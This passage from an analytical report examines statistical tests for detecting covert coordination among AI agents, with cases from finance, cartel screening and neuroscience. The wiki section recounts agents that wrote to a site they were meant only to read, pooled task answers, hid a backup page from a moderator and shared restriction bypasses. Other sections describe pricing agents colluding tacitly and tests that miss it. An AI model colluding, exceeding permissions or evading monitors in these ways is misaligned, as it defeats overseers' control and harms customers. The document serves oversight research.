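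A truncated shift avoids the artificial jump by comparing only the middle of one series with shifted stretches of the other. Harris gives the details in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (2020), and the method also works for categories such as tool calls. Yuan and Shou independently proved that it keeps false alarms at or below the chosen rate if one series is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour does not change over time. They shift one series by up to r rounds in either direction, count the alignments that score at least as high as the real one, including the real one itself, and divide by r + 1. The result can be as low as 0.05 only if r is at least 19, which means dropping 19 rounds from each end, so a 30-round session is too short.

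The remaining method pairs agents from different runs of the same task. An overseer with ten sessions of the metal market calculates the transfer entropy from seller A to seller B in each session and adds up the values. The overseer then repeatedly shuffles the B's among the sessions and recalculates the total each time. Harris calls this session permutation, and in his simulations it gave the correct false-alarm rate and still detected real links.

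| Method | What it keeps | What it disturbs besides the link | When it is valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling time points | How often each move occurs | Autocorrelation and task timing | Moves are independent over time |
| Circular shift | Order of moves, except at the join | Task timing; the end meets the start | Any starting point is equally likely, even across the join |
| Phase randomisation | Linear autocorrelation | Jumps, repeated values and task timing | Behaviour is stationary and Gaussian |
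| Truncated shift | Order of moves | Task timing; the ends are lost | One series is stationary |
| Pairing across runs | Each agent's whole series and task timing | Anything peculiar to one run | Runs are independent and comparable |

Pairing across runs is the best choice for short logs in which all agents' behavior changes with the stage of the task. If all sellers ask for more in early rounds and rush to sell in the last few, shifting one log in time compares A's opening moves with B's final ones. The time-shifted copies then lack a similarity that even honest sellers would have, so the real log looks suspicious. The copies in Riedl's number-guessing games may have had this weakness, since agents searching for a target are likely to behave differently as a game goes on. Pairing across runs avoids it by always comparing round 5 with round 5, whatever the shape of the trend.

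The method requires sessions with the same instructions, roles and length. If each session has its own news bulletin, for example, agents in the same session share a bulletin that partners from other sessions did not receive, and this shared input can look like a link. The method also misses coordination that is identical in every session, because sellers who always follow the same rota match partners from other sessions just as well as their own. A significant result shows only that A and B are linked, so the overseer still needs to compare influence from A to B with influence from B to A.

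The method also needs enough sessions. Harris recommends at least five, which allow 120 pairings and a smallest possible p-value of 1/120, or 0.008. With four sessions, the smallest is 1/24, just under 5%. These figures apply when testing all the sessions together. To judge one suspicious session, the overseer can compare its A only with the Bs of the other sessions, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/10 with ten sessions, and it takes 20 sessions to reach 5%.

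### Thousands of pairs

Even a test with the correct false-alarm rate will raise many false alarms if an overseer runs it on enough pairs. A system of 100 agents has 100 × 99 = 9,900 directed pairs. If no agent influences another, a 5% test will flag 495 pairs on average. The number in any one log can be well above or below this, because the tests are not independent. Each agent appears in 198 pairs, so one agent with an unusual series can produce many alarms at once. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) treats such correlated checks as equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

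The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 9,900 pairs, it lowers a threshold of 0.05 to about 0.000005. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%, but makes weak links very hard to detect.

False-discovery control allows some false alarms but limits their share among the flagged pairs. The standard procedure, by Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg, sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest. It finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most q × k/m, where q is the acceptable share of false alarms, and flags the first k pairs. With 9,900 pairs and q = 5%, a single flagged pair must have a p-value below 0.000005, as with Bonferroni. If the overseer flags 20 pairs, the 20th p-value only has to be below about 0.0001. On average, at most 5% of the flagged pairs will be false, provided that the tests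 are independent or positively dependent in a certain way and that the p-values are correct. Schessl's 81 associations had all passed this procedure before the correction for autocorrelation eliminated 34 of them.

Getting such small p-values from surrogate data takes many surrogate copies. With M copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(M + 1), so 2,000 copies cannot give less than 1/2,001, or about 0.0005. With 2,000 copies, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure flags nothing unless at least 99 pairs reach that minimum, and about five would reach it by chance. Reaching the Bonferroni threshold takes about 198,000 copies for every pair, which requires at least nine sessions if the copies come from pairing across runs. A p-value exactly at the minimum is also worth checking for mistakes. Murtuza first got 1/2,001 for the wiki log because of an error in how he selected the pairs.

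Testing the largest transfer entropy in the whole system takes less computation, because a few hundred copies are enough. For each copy, the overseer breaks the links between all the agents at once and records the highest value among the 9,900 pairs. A pair in the real log raises an alarm only if its transfer entropy exceeds 95% of these maxima. If no agents are linked, about one log in 20 will produce one or more false alarms. The test also accounts for dependence between pairs, because every copy contains all of them.

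### When collusion is rare

As in the earlier example of 1,000 sessions, most alarms will be false if real links are rare enough. If the base rate (the share of pairs that are really linked) is π, the test's power is w and its false-positive rate is α, then

share of alarms that are real = πw / (πw + (1 − π)α)

Suppose that 10 of the 9,900 pairs have a covert link, and that a test has 90% power and a false-positive rate of 1%. It will flag 9 of the linked pairs and about 99 of the other 9,890, so only one alarm in 12 is real. If autocorrelation raised the false-positive rate to 16.9%, as in Cliff and colleagues' Granger test, there would be almost 1,700 false alarms alongside the 9 real ones.

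An overseer can improve these odds by testing the flagged pairs again on a new, independent log. At a false-positive rate of 1%, about one of the 99 false alarms would recur, along with about eight of the nine real ones. But a second log removes only the false alarms that were due to chance. Two agents that receive the same bulletin at different times will trigger the alarm again, and so may two agents whose asks drift upwards in every session.

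## A real case: the wiki that AI agents used as a message board

In 2026, AI agents openly discussed their cooperation in a public log, which researchers can use to check whether a statistical test detects coordination that certainly took place. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Byrd and colleagues, 2026), from a research group called the Nightingale Collective, describes about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Most were on DSE wiki, a 25-year-old German site that had received 20 edits in the previous decade.

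The agents were working on timed research tasks, usually with five questions. In one case they believed they had almost 16 minutes for the first question and, after a long break, would get very little time for each of the others, so an answer another agent had already found was valuable. The task allowed them to read the internet but not to write to it, but they found a way to write to the wiki.

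Their first posts there, on 24 May, were lists of links. A volunteer moderator noticed them on 2 June and spent weeks deleting pages by hand. On 16 June the agents began to message one another explicitly and made about 13,000 edits over the next week, according to a timeline by the blogger Simon Willison. They asked for answers, pooled results and shared ways around their restrictions. On 19 June one agent noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so it made a backup page with a name starting with ZZZ. The next day an agent posted a way around a network restriction, and 14 minutes later another claimed it had worked. Von Arx and colleagues call this collusion because the agents worked together to do better on their task in ways OpenAI had not intended.

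Internet addresses related to OpenAI first visited the wiki on 21 June. The agents stopped a day later, apart from some edits on 1 and 2 July. Von Arx and colleagues think that OpenAI probably intervened, and that these agents were probably a different group from the one METR investigated. OpenAI acknowledged on 5 September that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) reports that the company called the incident misalignment, meaning that the agents had failed to follow human intentions, but did not say when it had learned of the incident. On 16 September, OpenAI published a voluntary framework for disclosing such incidents, along with six reports. None of the six is about the German wiki, but one describes models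 that used an internal software repository to exchange requests and answers across separate training samples, according to Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026).

### A test that could not fail

The Nightingale Collective released its data, and Murtuza used the 14,591 revisions (saved edits) under 3,103 labelled identities to measure the coordination statistically. His main test counts how many pairs of revisions made to the same page within 24 hours have two different authors. It then shuffles the authors' names among the revisions 2,000 times, leaving the pages and times unchanged, and repeats the count after each shuffle. If agents follow one another onto pages more often than they would by chance, the real count should be higher than almost all the shuffled ones.

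The first run seemed to show that, but the code had selected the pairs by the same author names that the test was supposed to examine. It had kept only pairs with different authors, as one might do to draw a network of links between agents. All 2,286,667 pairs therefore had two different authors, and the p-value was the minimum of 1/2,001.

A small example shows why this guarantees a positive result. Suppose agent A edits a page twice and agent B then edits it once. This gives three pairs of edits, but the code drops the pair formed by A's own two edits, so both remaining pairs have different authors. When the names are shuffled, B's name lands on the first or second edit in two thirds of the possible orders, and A is then the author of both edits in one of the remaining pairs. No order can score higher than the real one. In a larger log, nearly every shuffle scores lower, even if the agents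 never read one another's posts. Murtuza discovered the error because the number of pairs with different authors equalled the total number of pairs.

### The corrected result

The corrected test selects pairs without using the names. It also excludes eight very busy pages and all agents with fewer than five edits, which leaves 6,467 revisions by 606 agents. Of the 27,162 pairs, 24,052 (88.55%) had different authors.

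The shuffled logs had even more pairs of this kind, so the high count isn't evidence of coordination. If all 606 agents were equally active, two revisions picked at random would have different authors more than 99.8% of the time, though the figure would be somewhat lower if a few agents wrote much more than the rest. The real log therefore had more same-author pairs than chance would produce, whereas coordination was expected to produce fewer. Murtuza attributes this to single agents building long pages of links over several consecutive edits.

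He repeated the test with other minimum numbers of edits.

| Minimum edits per agent | Pairs | Pairs with different authors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61,784 | 94.37% |
| 3 | 42,362 | 91.96% |
| 5 | 27,162 | 88.55% |
| 10 | 9,306 | 78.70% |

Murtuza attributes the falling percentages to the more active agents, which return to their own pages more often. But part of the fall is automatic, because an agent with only one edit can't form a pair with itself, so dropping such agents removes only pairs with different authors.

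The p-value was about 0.001 in every row. This is 2/2,001, the lowest value a two-sided test can give with 2,000 shuffles. It means no shuffled log had as few pairs with different authors as the real one. It doesn't measure how far the real log was from chance, or whether the effect was equally strong at each threshold.

### How a log full of coordination fails the test

The agents nevertheless coordinated in plain words. Murtuza searched 13,692 revisions for the vocabulary of communication and found it in 4,320 of them (31.6%). One example reads "R3 confirmed, urgent status request for next cohort", where R3 is the third question. A person read a sample of 132 of these revisions, and every one contained at least one strong term, such as "relay" or "cohort". The check rules out matches that rest only on weak cues, such as an @ sign inside a web address, but it doesn't show how many messages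 the search missed.

The test can miss all this. Suppose that five agents spend a day exchanging answers on one page and that each posts three messages in a row. The 15 messages form 105 pairs, of which 90 (86%) have different authors. Shuffling the names across the whole wiki would raise that share to more than 99%. The test would therefore find more same-author pairs than the shuffle produces, even though every message was part of the exchange.

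Shuffling is invalid here for the same reason it is invalid for most time series. An agent that has just edited a page is likely to edit it again soon, and shuffling removes this pattern along with any link between agents. The test therefore compares the real log with one in which no agent works in sessions, and the difference it found comes from how individual agents edit.

The shuffled logs also preserve some of the coordination. If 30 agents agreed to meet on one page at noon, 30 revisions would still appear there at noon after every shuffle, so the meeting itself could not count as evidence of coordination. Since nearly all the shuffled pairs already have different authors, the real log has almost no room to score higher. Even if no agent edited the same page twice in a day, the real log's score would exceed the average shuffle's by less than 0.2 percentage points, assuming equally active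 agents. Murtuza warns that with 606 agents of similar size, the test has limited power to detect moderate coordination.

A simpler measure does little better. Murtuza marks a revision as coordinated if a different agent made the previous edit to the same page less than 24 hours earlier. This applies to 62% of all revisions and 73% of those that contain communication. Most of the difference comes from edits that create a page, which have no previous edit and so can't be marked as coordinated. They make up 29% of all revisions but only 18% of those with communication. Without them, the shares are about 87% and 89%, so the measure hardly distinguishes agents that are talking to one another from agents that are just using the same page.

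### Busy pages and lost records

Adding the eight busy pages to the corrected test increases the number of pairs from 27,162 to 556,513, so eight of the 2,655 pages supply 95% of the pairs. They supply so many because a page with n revisions in a day produces n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which means ten revisions give 45 pairs and a thousand give almost half a million. Adding these pages also raises the share of pairs with different authors from 88.55% to 95.17%. Most of the eight are general pages, such as a test page or a list of recent changes, which almost every visitor edits whether or not it is responding to anyone. They can make agents look connected, much as a shared input can.

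Murtuza at first removed these busy pages from the whole study. That was a mistake too, because the busiest, with 2,327 revisions by 342 agents, was almost certainly the wiki's front page. The agents vandalised it repeatedly, and the moderator restored it at least nine times. Murtuza now leaves the busy pages out only when he analyses pairs and networks, so the pair test still excludes anything the agents arranged on them. Calculating the share for each page separately and averaging the results would limit the influence of busy pages without discarding them.

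His other two errors hid real behaviour. One was to give each revision a single label, using the first rule that matched. The broad rule for coordination came early and matched most of the revisions, so four rarer kinds of behaviour had counts of zero. Murtuza now allows several labels per revision. The other error was to search too narrowly for communication. He looked for general words such as "message" and "reply" and found only 33 revisions. He found the other 4,287 after he read samples of the posts and learned which words the agents used.

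The last error came from three faults in linking the records. Murtuza had removed the least active agents before he matched revisions to deletions, which excluded many agents that had appeared only once, to restore a page. Page names had a prefix in one file but not in another, so none of the 5,217 recorded deletions matched a revision. Correcting the names matched 3,969 of them. A standard date-reading function also silently discarded timestamps in an unexpected format. After these repairs, the data showed 62 revisions in which 53 agent identities recreated pages that the moderator had deleted.

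For the matched deletions, pages had on average 0.6 fewer revisions in the week after deletion than in the week before (p ≈ 10⁻¹⁰⁷). Murtuza reads this as a sign that deletion discouraged further editing. The p-value is very strong evidence that activity fell, but the comparison has no control group of pages that the moderator left alone. A page made for one timed task would probably go quiet anyway, and almost all agent activity on the wiki ended on 22 June.

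### What a directed test would need

Murtuza's test counts a pair the same whichever agent edited first. Unlike a Granger test or an estimate of transfer entropy, it doesn't measure whether one agent's past improves the prediction of another's next move. Its 24-hour window is also very wide for agents that could pick up and use a new method within 14 minutes.

The log contains too few revisions per agent to test each pair of agents separately. The labelled identities average fewer than five revisions each, and even the 606 more active ones average about 11. Those 606 agents form 366,630 directed pairs. An analyst would have to pool the pairs and test a general question, such as whether agents become more likely to post a piece of information shortly after another agent has posted it, after accounting for their own earlier posts. Pooling still requires reliable identities, because one agent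 writing under two names would look like one agent influencing another.

The analyst would also need to know which question each agent had and when it started. Two agents with the same question may open the same page and post the same answer without reading each other's posts. Arbitrary strings are better evidence of influence than correct answers. Two agents are unlikely to independently invent the same name for a ZZZ backup page, so if a second agent uses the name soon after the first one posts it, it probably read the post or got the name from someone who had.

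The revision log shows what agents wrote but not what they read, so it would miss an agent that took an answer from the wiki and submitted it without posting anything. Finding such influence requires records of page views and of the answers each agent submitted. The agents' reasoning would also help, but Von Arx and colleagues note that it is internal to OpenAI.

Some of the messages are missing as well. DSE wiki saves only edits of more than 64 characters, and a bare answer can easily be shorter. Fortune (2026) reports that the Nightingale Collective has since identified several other sites where agents, apparently OpenAI's, posted messages and shared data. If agent B copied an answer from one of those sites, a test that uses only wiki data might attribute the influence to whichever agent first posted the same answer on the wiki.

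## What these tests have achieved in finance and competition policy

On the German wiki, anyone could read the agents' messages and see that the pair test had missed real coordination. Economists have run Granger tests on prices and returns since at least the early 1980s, usually without such clear evidence to check the results against. The value of the results depends largely on what else the economists knew about the firms.

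### Links between financial firms

In *Econometric Measures of Connectedness and Systemic Risk*, Billio, Getmansky and colleagues (2011) tried to measure how easily losses could spread through the financial system. They took the monthly returns from 1994 to 2008 of 100 institutions, made up of the 25 largest in each of four groups (banks, brokers, insurers and hedge funds), and ran a Granger test on every pair in 36-month windows.

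| Period | Significant links | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1994–1996 | 583 | 6% |
| 1996–1998 | 856 | 9% |
| 2002–2004 | 611 | 6% |
| 2006–2008 | 1,244 | 13% |

As with 100 agents, a 5% test would flag about 495 pairs by chance. In simulations without influence, the share of pairs flagged exceeded 5.5% only one time in 20. The count for 1994–1996 is therefore only just above what chance produces, while the count for 2006–2008 is far above it. Even in 2006–2008, between 430 and 495 of the links were probably false alarms, so the total is more informative than any single link.

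The direction of the links is harder to interpret. In 2006–2008, 142 of the 625 possible links from banks to hedge funds were significant, but only 31 of the 625 in the other direction were, which is what chance alone would give. Billio and colleagues suggest that banks matter more because they lend to the other institutions. But they note that hedge funds hold assets that seldom trade, which smooths their reported returns. Mortgage losses that hit bank shares in October may therefore appear partly in hedge funds' reported returns for November, which would make banks seem to influence hedge funds.

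Billio and colleagues checked for shared shocks by removing the part of each return that the S&P 500 share index explained, and they found the same pattern. This adjustment accounts for shocks to the whole stock market, but not for shocks confined to finance. The number of links also tended to rise when a single common factor explained more of the variation in returns (the correlation was 0.50). Both shared shocks and real links that multiply in a crisis would produce this correlation.

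There is no list of the true channels between these firms, so the main check is whether the count rises before a crisis. It rose around the near-collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management in 1998 and again around the crisis of 2007–2009. However, the 2006–2008 window includes much of the second crisis, and the count was also significantly high in 2002–2004, when there was no crisis. Billio and colleagues write that their measures "seem to contain predictive power in out-of-sample tests", even after allowing for leverage and liquidity, and a stronger claim would be hard to support with only two crises to predict.

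### Which cities share a gasoline market

Competition authorities use price tests more narrowly, to decide which firms compete with one another before judging whether a merger is harmful. In *Causality Tests for Market Extent Applied to Petroleum Products*, Slade (1983) proposed using Granger tests for this. If two cities belong to one market, a high price in the first attracts supplies from the second, so each city's past prices should help to predict the other's. Slade describes a market as the area within which collusion must take place, because a cartel that covered a smaller area would lose sales to outsiders. Her test can therefore help identify areas where a cartel could work, but a positive result doesn't mean that one exists.

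She collected weekly wholesale gasoline prices from March 1981 to February 1982 for two cities in each of three regions. Her regressions used five past prices from each city and a curved trend. She needed the trend because prices in all six cities had risen after federal price controls ended and then fallen in a worldwide oil glut, which could have made any two cities' prices appear linked.

Nearly all the gasoline in the inland Southeast came from the Gulf coast through two pipelines. One of these continued to the Northeast, which also had its own refineries and foreign imports. Almost no gasoline moved between the East and West coasts. Before running her tests, Slade therefore expected strong links within the Southeast, weaker ones with the Northeast and none with the West Coast. The tests rejected independence in 83% of cases within the Southeast, 25% with the Northeast and 4% with the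 West Coast. This is the order she expected, and 4% is about the rate that false alarms alone would produce.

This is better support than the financial networks have, but it rests on little data. The 83% is five out of six tests, all on the same two cities, covering both directions in three versions of the data. An appendix shows no significant link in either direction between Los Angeles and San Francisco. Perhaps they were separate markets, or perhaps a year of weekly prices was too short to reveal the link. If the test can miss a link between two Californian cities, finding no link between California and the Southeast is weak evidence that they are separate markets. Slade warns that a statistical test can never establish conclusively that two regions are in different markets.

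Shared costs are a more serious problem. If refiners pass on a rise in crude oil prices a week sooner in one city than in another, the first city's gasoline price will predict the second's even if no gasoline could travel between them. Slade considered adding the price of crude to her regressions, but it varied greatly with the source of the oil, so she relied on the trend instead, which is smooth and can't account for a sudden change in costs. Her two southeastern cities bought from Gulf Coast refineries through the same pipelines, so some of the link between their prices may have come from the refineries.

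Baker (1987), in *Why Price Correlations Do Not Define Antitrust Markets*, objects to simple price correlations because changes in interest rates can move car and truck prices together, even if few buyers would switch between the two and no factory could easily change from making one to making the other. Conversely, if each cost change affects only Ford or only Chevrolet, their prices may show little correlation, even though the two companies could raise prices a great deal by colluding.

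Baker prefers to look at what happens when costs rise for one firm alone. If the firm can't pass any of the increase on to its customers, competitors are holding its price down. If it can, its sales will fall by some amount, and the ratio of the two changes gives the slope of the demand it faces:

slope = change in quantity sold / change in price

If a cost change affects every firm in a group and no others, the same calculation shows whether the group could profitably act as a cartel. Such a change is close to an intervention, because it comes from outside the market rather than from one firm's reaction to another. These changes may be hard to find, whereas a price test needs only prices.

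That convenience may explain why the tests survived the criticism. *HMG Review Project* (Nieberding, 2009), a consultant's comment to the US Federal Trade Commission, lists Granger tests among the price tests that economists routinely use to define markets. *Limits and Uses of Price Tests for Market Definition* (Boshoff) reports that critics also consider some of the more advanced tests misleading in small samples.

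### Screens for cartels

Authorities that want to find collusion itself often use screens, which are tests for patterns that cartels tend to leave in prices or bids. A screen doesn't test whether one firm's past predicts another's next move. For example, it may measure how far apart the bids are. For bids of $98, $100 and $102, the standard deviation is 2% of the average, while for bids of $85, $100 and $115, it is 15%. Unusually close bids may mean the bidders have agreed on a price and are only pretending to compete.

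Screens can detect some kinds of collusion that a directed test would miss.

| What the sellers do | What a screen can measure | What a directed test finds |
|---|---|---|
| All hold the same price | Low variation in price | Nothing, because no price changes |
| Take turns winning, in a fixed order | Rotation of winners | Nothing, because each seller's own past predicts its moves |
| Raise prices together when an agreement begins | A break in the average price | Possibly a false link, because behaviour is not stable |
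| Follow a price leader | Little, unless prices also bunch together | Influence, whether or not the sellers are colluding |

Past prosecutions also provide confirmed cartels for training and testing screens. Idowu and colleagues describe work that trained several machine-learning models on data from cartel cases. Features such as the spread of bids and the rotation of winners reliably separated collusive tenders from competitive ones, though they give no hit rates. They also report that models trained in one country can work well in others, and that some screens remain useful when only some of the bidders collude. All these models were trained on detected cartels, which may have been clumsier than those that escaped detection.

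A screen can also raise false alarms, because competitors with the same steady costs may charge the same steady price without any agreement. According to Idowu and colleagues, authorities treat an alarm as a reason to audit the records more closely. In wholesale electricity markets, for instance, regulators routinely screen for compressed prices and for producers that seem to withhold capacity together.

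### When a rival reacts to a price cut

Tacit collusion relies on sellers expecting that a price cut will bring retaliation, so there is no agreement for an audit to find. Suppose that in the metal market seller A cuts its ask from $94 to $92, and seller B does the same a round later. B may be punishing A so that A learns not to undercut, or it may just be trying to keep its buyers, which is ordinary competition. A Granger test gives a positive result in either case, because A's past ask helps predict B's next one.

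Unlike the other explanation, tacit collusion implies that the sellers should return to the high price once the punishment is over, and that A should end up worse off than if it had never cut its price. A log is rarely enough to tell which explanation is right, because A may have cut its price for a reason that also affected B, such as a fall in demand.

The economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020) answered the question for one kind of pricing algorithm by forcing a price cut themselves. They simulated a market in which two programs set prices using Q-learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error how profitable each action is in each situation. Each program remembered only the previous period's prices. In this market, competition leads to a price of about 1.47, and a monopolist would charge about 1.92. The programs settled on high prices after at least hundreds of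 thousands of periods, and their profits were on average 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

In each of 1,000 sessions, the experimenters then made one program cut its price for a single period, by the amount that would earn it the most in that period. The other program kept following the strategy it had learned. It responded by cutting its own price sharply, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. When the price had been 1.78, the other program cut its price by about 13% whether the forced cut was small or large. After a small forced cut, both programs cut their prices further before the prices recovered, which a seller that only matched its rival would not have done.

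The forced cut lowered the first program's total profits (with later profits counting for less) by 3% to 4% on average, and in more than 95% of cases it did not raise them. Calvano and colleagues also tested programs that could not sustain a punishment. Those with no memory of past prices earned only slightly more than the coarse set of available prices would explain. High prices therefore depended on the ability to react to a cut, which is good evidence of tacit collusion.

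A Granger test on the log from after the market settled would have found no influence between the programs. In 64% of the sessions both programs charged a constant price, and in nearly all the others prices followed a repeating cycle, so the transfer entropy is zero in both directions, as it is for sellers who alternate out of habit. The threat of punishment kept prices high, but neither program cut prices, so the punishment never appeared in the log. Earlier parts of the log do contain reactions, because the programs were still trying random prices, but their strategies were also still changing, and the standard test assumes stable behaviour.

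### Language models that set prices

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices in the same simulated market for 300 periods. The copies could see each other's past prices but could not exchange messages. They were instructed to maximise long-run profit, and nothing in the instructions suggested that they collude. One version of the instructions added a warning not to undermine profitability, and the other added a reminder that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. Fish and colleagues ran 21 sessions with each version, and prices rose above the competitive level with both. Profits were close to the monopoly level with the warning and lower with the reminder.

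The result also holds for a newer model. In a February 2026 experiment, included in the paper's current version (August 2026), GPT-5.2 agents with the profitability warning charged an average of 1.79 over the last 50 periods.

Fish and colleagues then ran what amounts to a Granger test with one lag. They predicted each agent's price from its own previous price and its rival's, using the last 200 periods of every session. With the profitability warning, the weight on the rival's price was 0.103, so a rival's cut of one dollar predicted a cut of about ten cents in the next period. With the reminder about undercutting, the weight was 0.022, which is not significant at the 5% level. Yet the average price in those sessions was 1.69, well above 1.47. An overseer relying on this test would have missed the second group of agents, even though their customers were overpaying.

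Fish and colleagues describe the positive weights as consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments, which they are. They are also consistent with competition. Suppose a seller always chooses the price that earns it the most against its rival's last price. In this market model, near the competitive price, such a seller changes its own price by a fraction

s² / (1 − s)

of any change in its rival's, where s is each seller's share of all potential sales. At the competitive price s is about 0.47, so the fraction is about 0.42. That is four times the weight of 0.103 that Fish and colleagues found. The effect of a rival's cut builds up over time if the cut lasts, because each agent's price also depends on its own previous price (with a weight of 0.484). Even so, the total response is only 0.103/(1 − 0.484), or about 0.20. A purely competitive seller would therefore look more responsive to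 its rival than these agents did.

The agents' written plans provide better evidence. Each agent received its plans again in the next period, and some plans included warnings against starting a price war. Fish and colleagues returned the simulation to an early period, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose a price again. Over 3,024 trials, prices were 0.039 higher than in the original sessions. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered prices by 0.038 over 4,032 trials. In these replay tests, the experimenters also erased the agent's separate notes on what it had learned. That change alone can't explain why prices rose in one experiment and fell in the other, so the content of the plans must have affected the prices.

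Even an overseer who could read the plans would have found little evidence in them. Of their 88,419 sentences, only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. The replays show that a wish to avoid price wars can keep prices up. But neither experiment forced a rival to cut its price, so neither shows whether an agent would punish such a cut.

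## What these tests have achieved in neuroscience

Neuroscientists can sometimes check a Granger test against the true connections, which economists can seldom do for links between firms. They can simulate a network in which they chose every connection, take the connections from anatomical studies, implant electrodes in an animal to see which region becomes active first, or silence a region and watch what happens elsewhere. They can then count how many true connections a test finds and how many false ones it reports.

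### Brain scans that reverse the direction

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects neural activity indirectly, through a change in blood flow that follows the activity and builds up and fades over several seconds. *Network modelling methods for FMRI* (Smith, Miller and colleagues, 2011) tested how well various methods could recover a known network from simulated scans, using 28 simulations with 50 artificial subjects. According to the summary on the FMRIB Analysis Group's *NetSim* page, lag-based methods, which include Granger tests, performed very poorly. Partial correlation, which ignores the order of events, was among the best at detecting connections, but the direction of those connections was hard to recover with any method.

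The simulations also showed that it was extremely damaging to draw the boundaries of brain regions wrongly, so that one signal mixed several regions. An overseer makes a similar mistake by recording two agents' messages under one name.

Granger tests have done better in other simulations. *Effective connectivity* (Valdes-Sosa, Roebroeck and colleagues, 2011) cites several that supported their use on fMRI, and one in which they did better than a rival approach on long series and worse on short ones. Results depend partly on how the simulator represents blood flow. A later benchmark, *Estimating feedforward and feedback effective connections from fMRI time series*, used the same simulator with some networks taken from macaque anatomy, but it acknowledges that any simulator's realism is open to question.

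Blood flow can reverse the apparent direction of influence because its timing differs between regions. Suppose region X drives region Y within 10 milliseconds, but the blood response peaks after six seconds in X and after four in Y. Y's signal then peaks almost two seconds before X's, so a Granger test would probably indicate that Y drives X, and more data would make this wrong result more statistically significant.

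*Identifying Neural Drivers with Functional MRI* (David, Guillemain and colleagues, 2008) found this error in rats with an inherited form of epilepsy. Earlier recordings had traced the seizures to an area of the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch. In unpublished experiments by another group, a toxin that silenced this area suppressed the seizures. David and colleagues scanned six rats, taking an image every three seconds, and recorded five others with electrodes in the cortex and two deeper regions, the striatum and the thalamus.

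| Pair of regions | Granger test on raw scans | Granger test after correcting for blood flow | Electrodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex and striatum | Striatum leads (p < 0.001) | Cortex leads (p = 0.038) | Cortex leads |
| Cortex and thalamus | No clear direction | Cortex leads (p = 0.002) | Cortex leads |
| Striatum and thalamus | Striatum leads (p = 0.023) | Striatum leads (p = 0.046) | No consistent direction |

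On the raw scans, the Granger test wrongly identified the striatum as the source. The cortex acted first but had the slowest blood response, with a half-width of 21 seconds, compared with 8.5 in the striatum and 7 in the thalamus. To correct for this, the team fitted a model of the blood response to each region and used it to estimate neural activity. The same test, run on those estimates, correctly identified the cortex.

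The corrected test still indicated that the striatum led the thalamus, but in the electrode recordings, electrical spikes peaked in the thalamus an average of 4.5 milliseconds before the striatum. Results also varied between rats, and the pattern was clear only for the group as a whole. The cortex's blood response was abnormally slow in these animals, so the error may be less severe in healthy brains.

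Scans three seconds apart cannot show delays of a few milliseconds between spikes. The test could work only because the seizures took about 1.5 seconds to spread from the cortex. *BOLD Granger Causality Reflects Vascular Anatomy* reports that with scans 1.2 seconds apart, the uncertainty about the blood signal's timing approached 50 milliseconds as noise fell. But better measurement would not remove the main problem, which is that knowing exactly when blood flow changed does not show when the neurons fired.

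In *Is Granger Causality a Viable Technique for Analyzing fMRI Data?*, Wen, Rangarajan and Ding (2013) point out that neuroscientists often want to know only how a Granger value changes between two experimental conditions. That comparison is safer if the blood response is the same in both.

### Recordings of individual neurons

Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes, which electrodes can time to the millisecond. In *Extending Transfer Entropy Improves Identification of Effective Connectivity* (2011), Ito, Hansen and colleagues simulated 1,000 neurons with 100 connections each and delays of 1 to 20 milliseconds. They analysed 30 minutes of spikes from 100 of the neurons and repeated the simulation eight times.

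| Method | True connections found at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Transfer entropy at a delay of 1 ms | 36% |
| Transfer entropy at delays of 1 to 30 ms | 69% |
| The same, with up to five past time steps from each neuron | 73% |
| Cross-correlation at delays of 1 to 30 ms | 65% |

Most of the improvement came from trying more delays. Cross-correlation, which ignores the target's own past, did about as well as the extended versions of transfer entropy, given the variation between simulations. Transfer entropy was better at finding inhibitory connections, which make the target less likely to fire. Inhibitory connections made up 16% of the true connections found by the best version of transfer entropy and 6% of those found by cross-correlation. Ito and colleagues chose some settings that worked best on these data, so the results may slightly overstate performance.

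The choice of lag matters for brain scans too. *Disentangling causal webs in the brain using functional magnetic resonance imaging* describes a lag-based method that is accurate only if the lag matches the time scale of the underlying system, and notes that nobody yet knows how to ensure this in practice.

The 100 recorded neurons form 9,900 directed pairs, as many as the 100 agents in the earlier example. About 7.3% of the pairs, or roughly 720, had a connection strong enough to count. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best method would report about 530 true connections and 90 false ones. If only ten pairs were linked, as in the earlier example, most of the connections it reported would be false. Much of the method's apparent reliability therefore comes from how common connections are in the simulated network.

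The method also needed a lot of data. A one-minute recording revealed about 30% of the connections and contained about 230 spikes from each excitatory neuron (a neuron that makes its targets more likely to fire). Extending the recording to 30 minutes, or about 6,800 spikes per excitatory neuron, improved the results, but most of the improvement came in the first 15 minutes. Coarse timing was as harmful as short recordings. When Ito and colleagues grouped the spikes into intervals longer than 25 milliseconds, every version of transfer entropy found at most a quarter of the connections, because a spike and its effect usually fell into the same interval.

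In *Model-Free Reconstruction of Excitatory Neuronal Connectivity from Calcium Imaging Signals* (2012), Stetter, Battaglia and colleagues faced this problem with neurons grown in a dish. In calcium imaging, a dye changes brightness when a neuron fires. A camera can follow more than 1,000 cells at once, but it takes only one frame every few tens of milliseconds. The team tested its method on an hour of simulated images of about 100 neurons, on which ordinary transfer entropy did worse than guessing.

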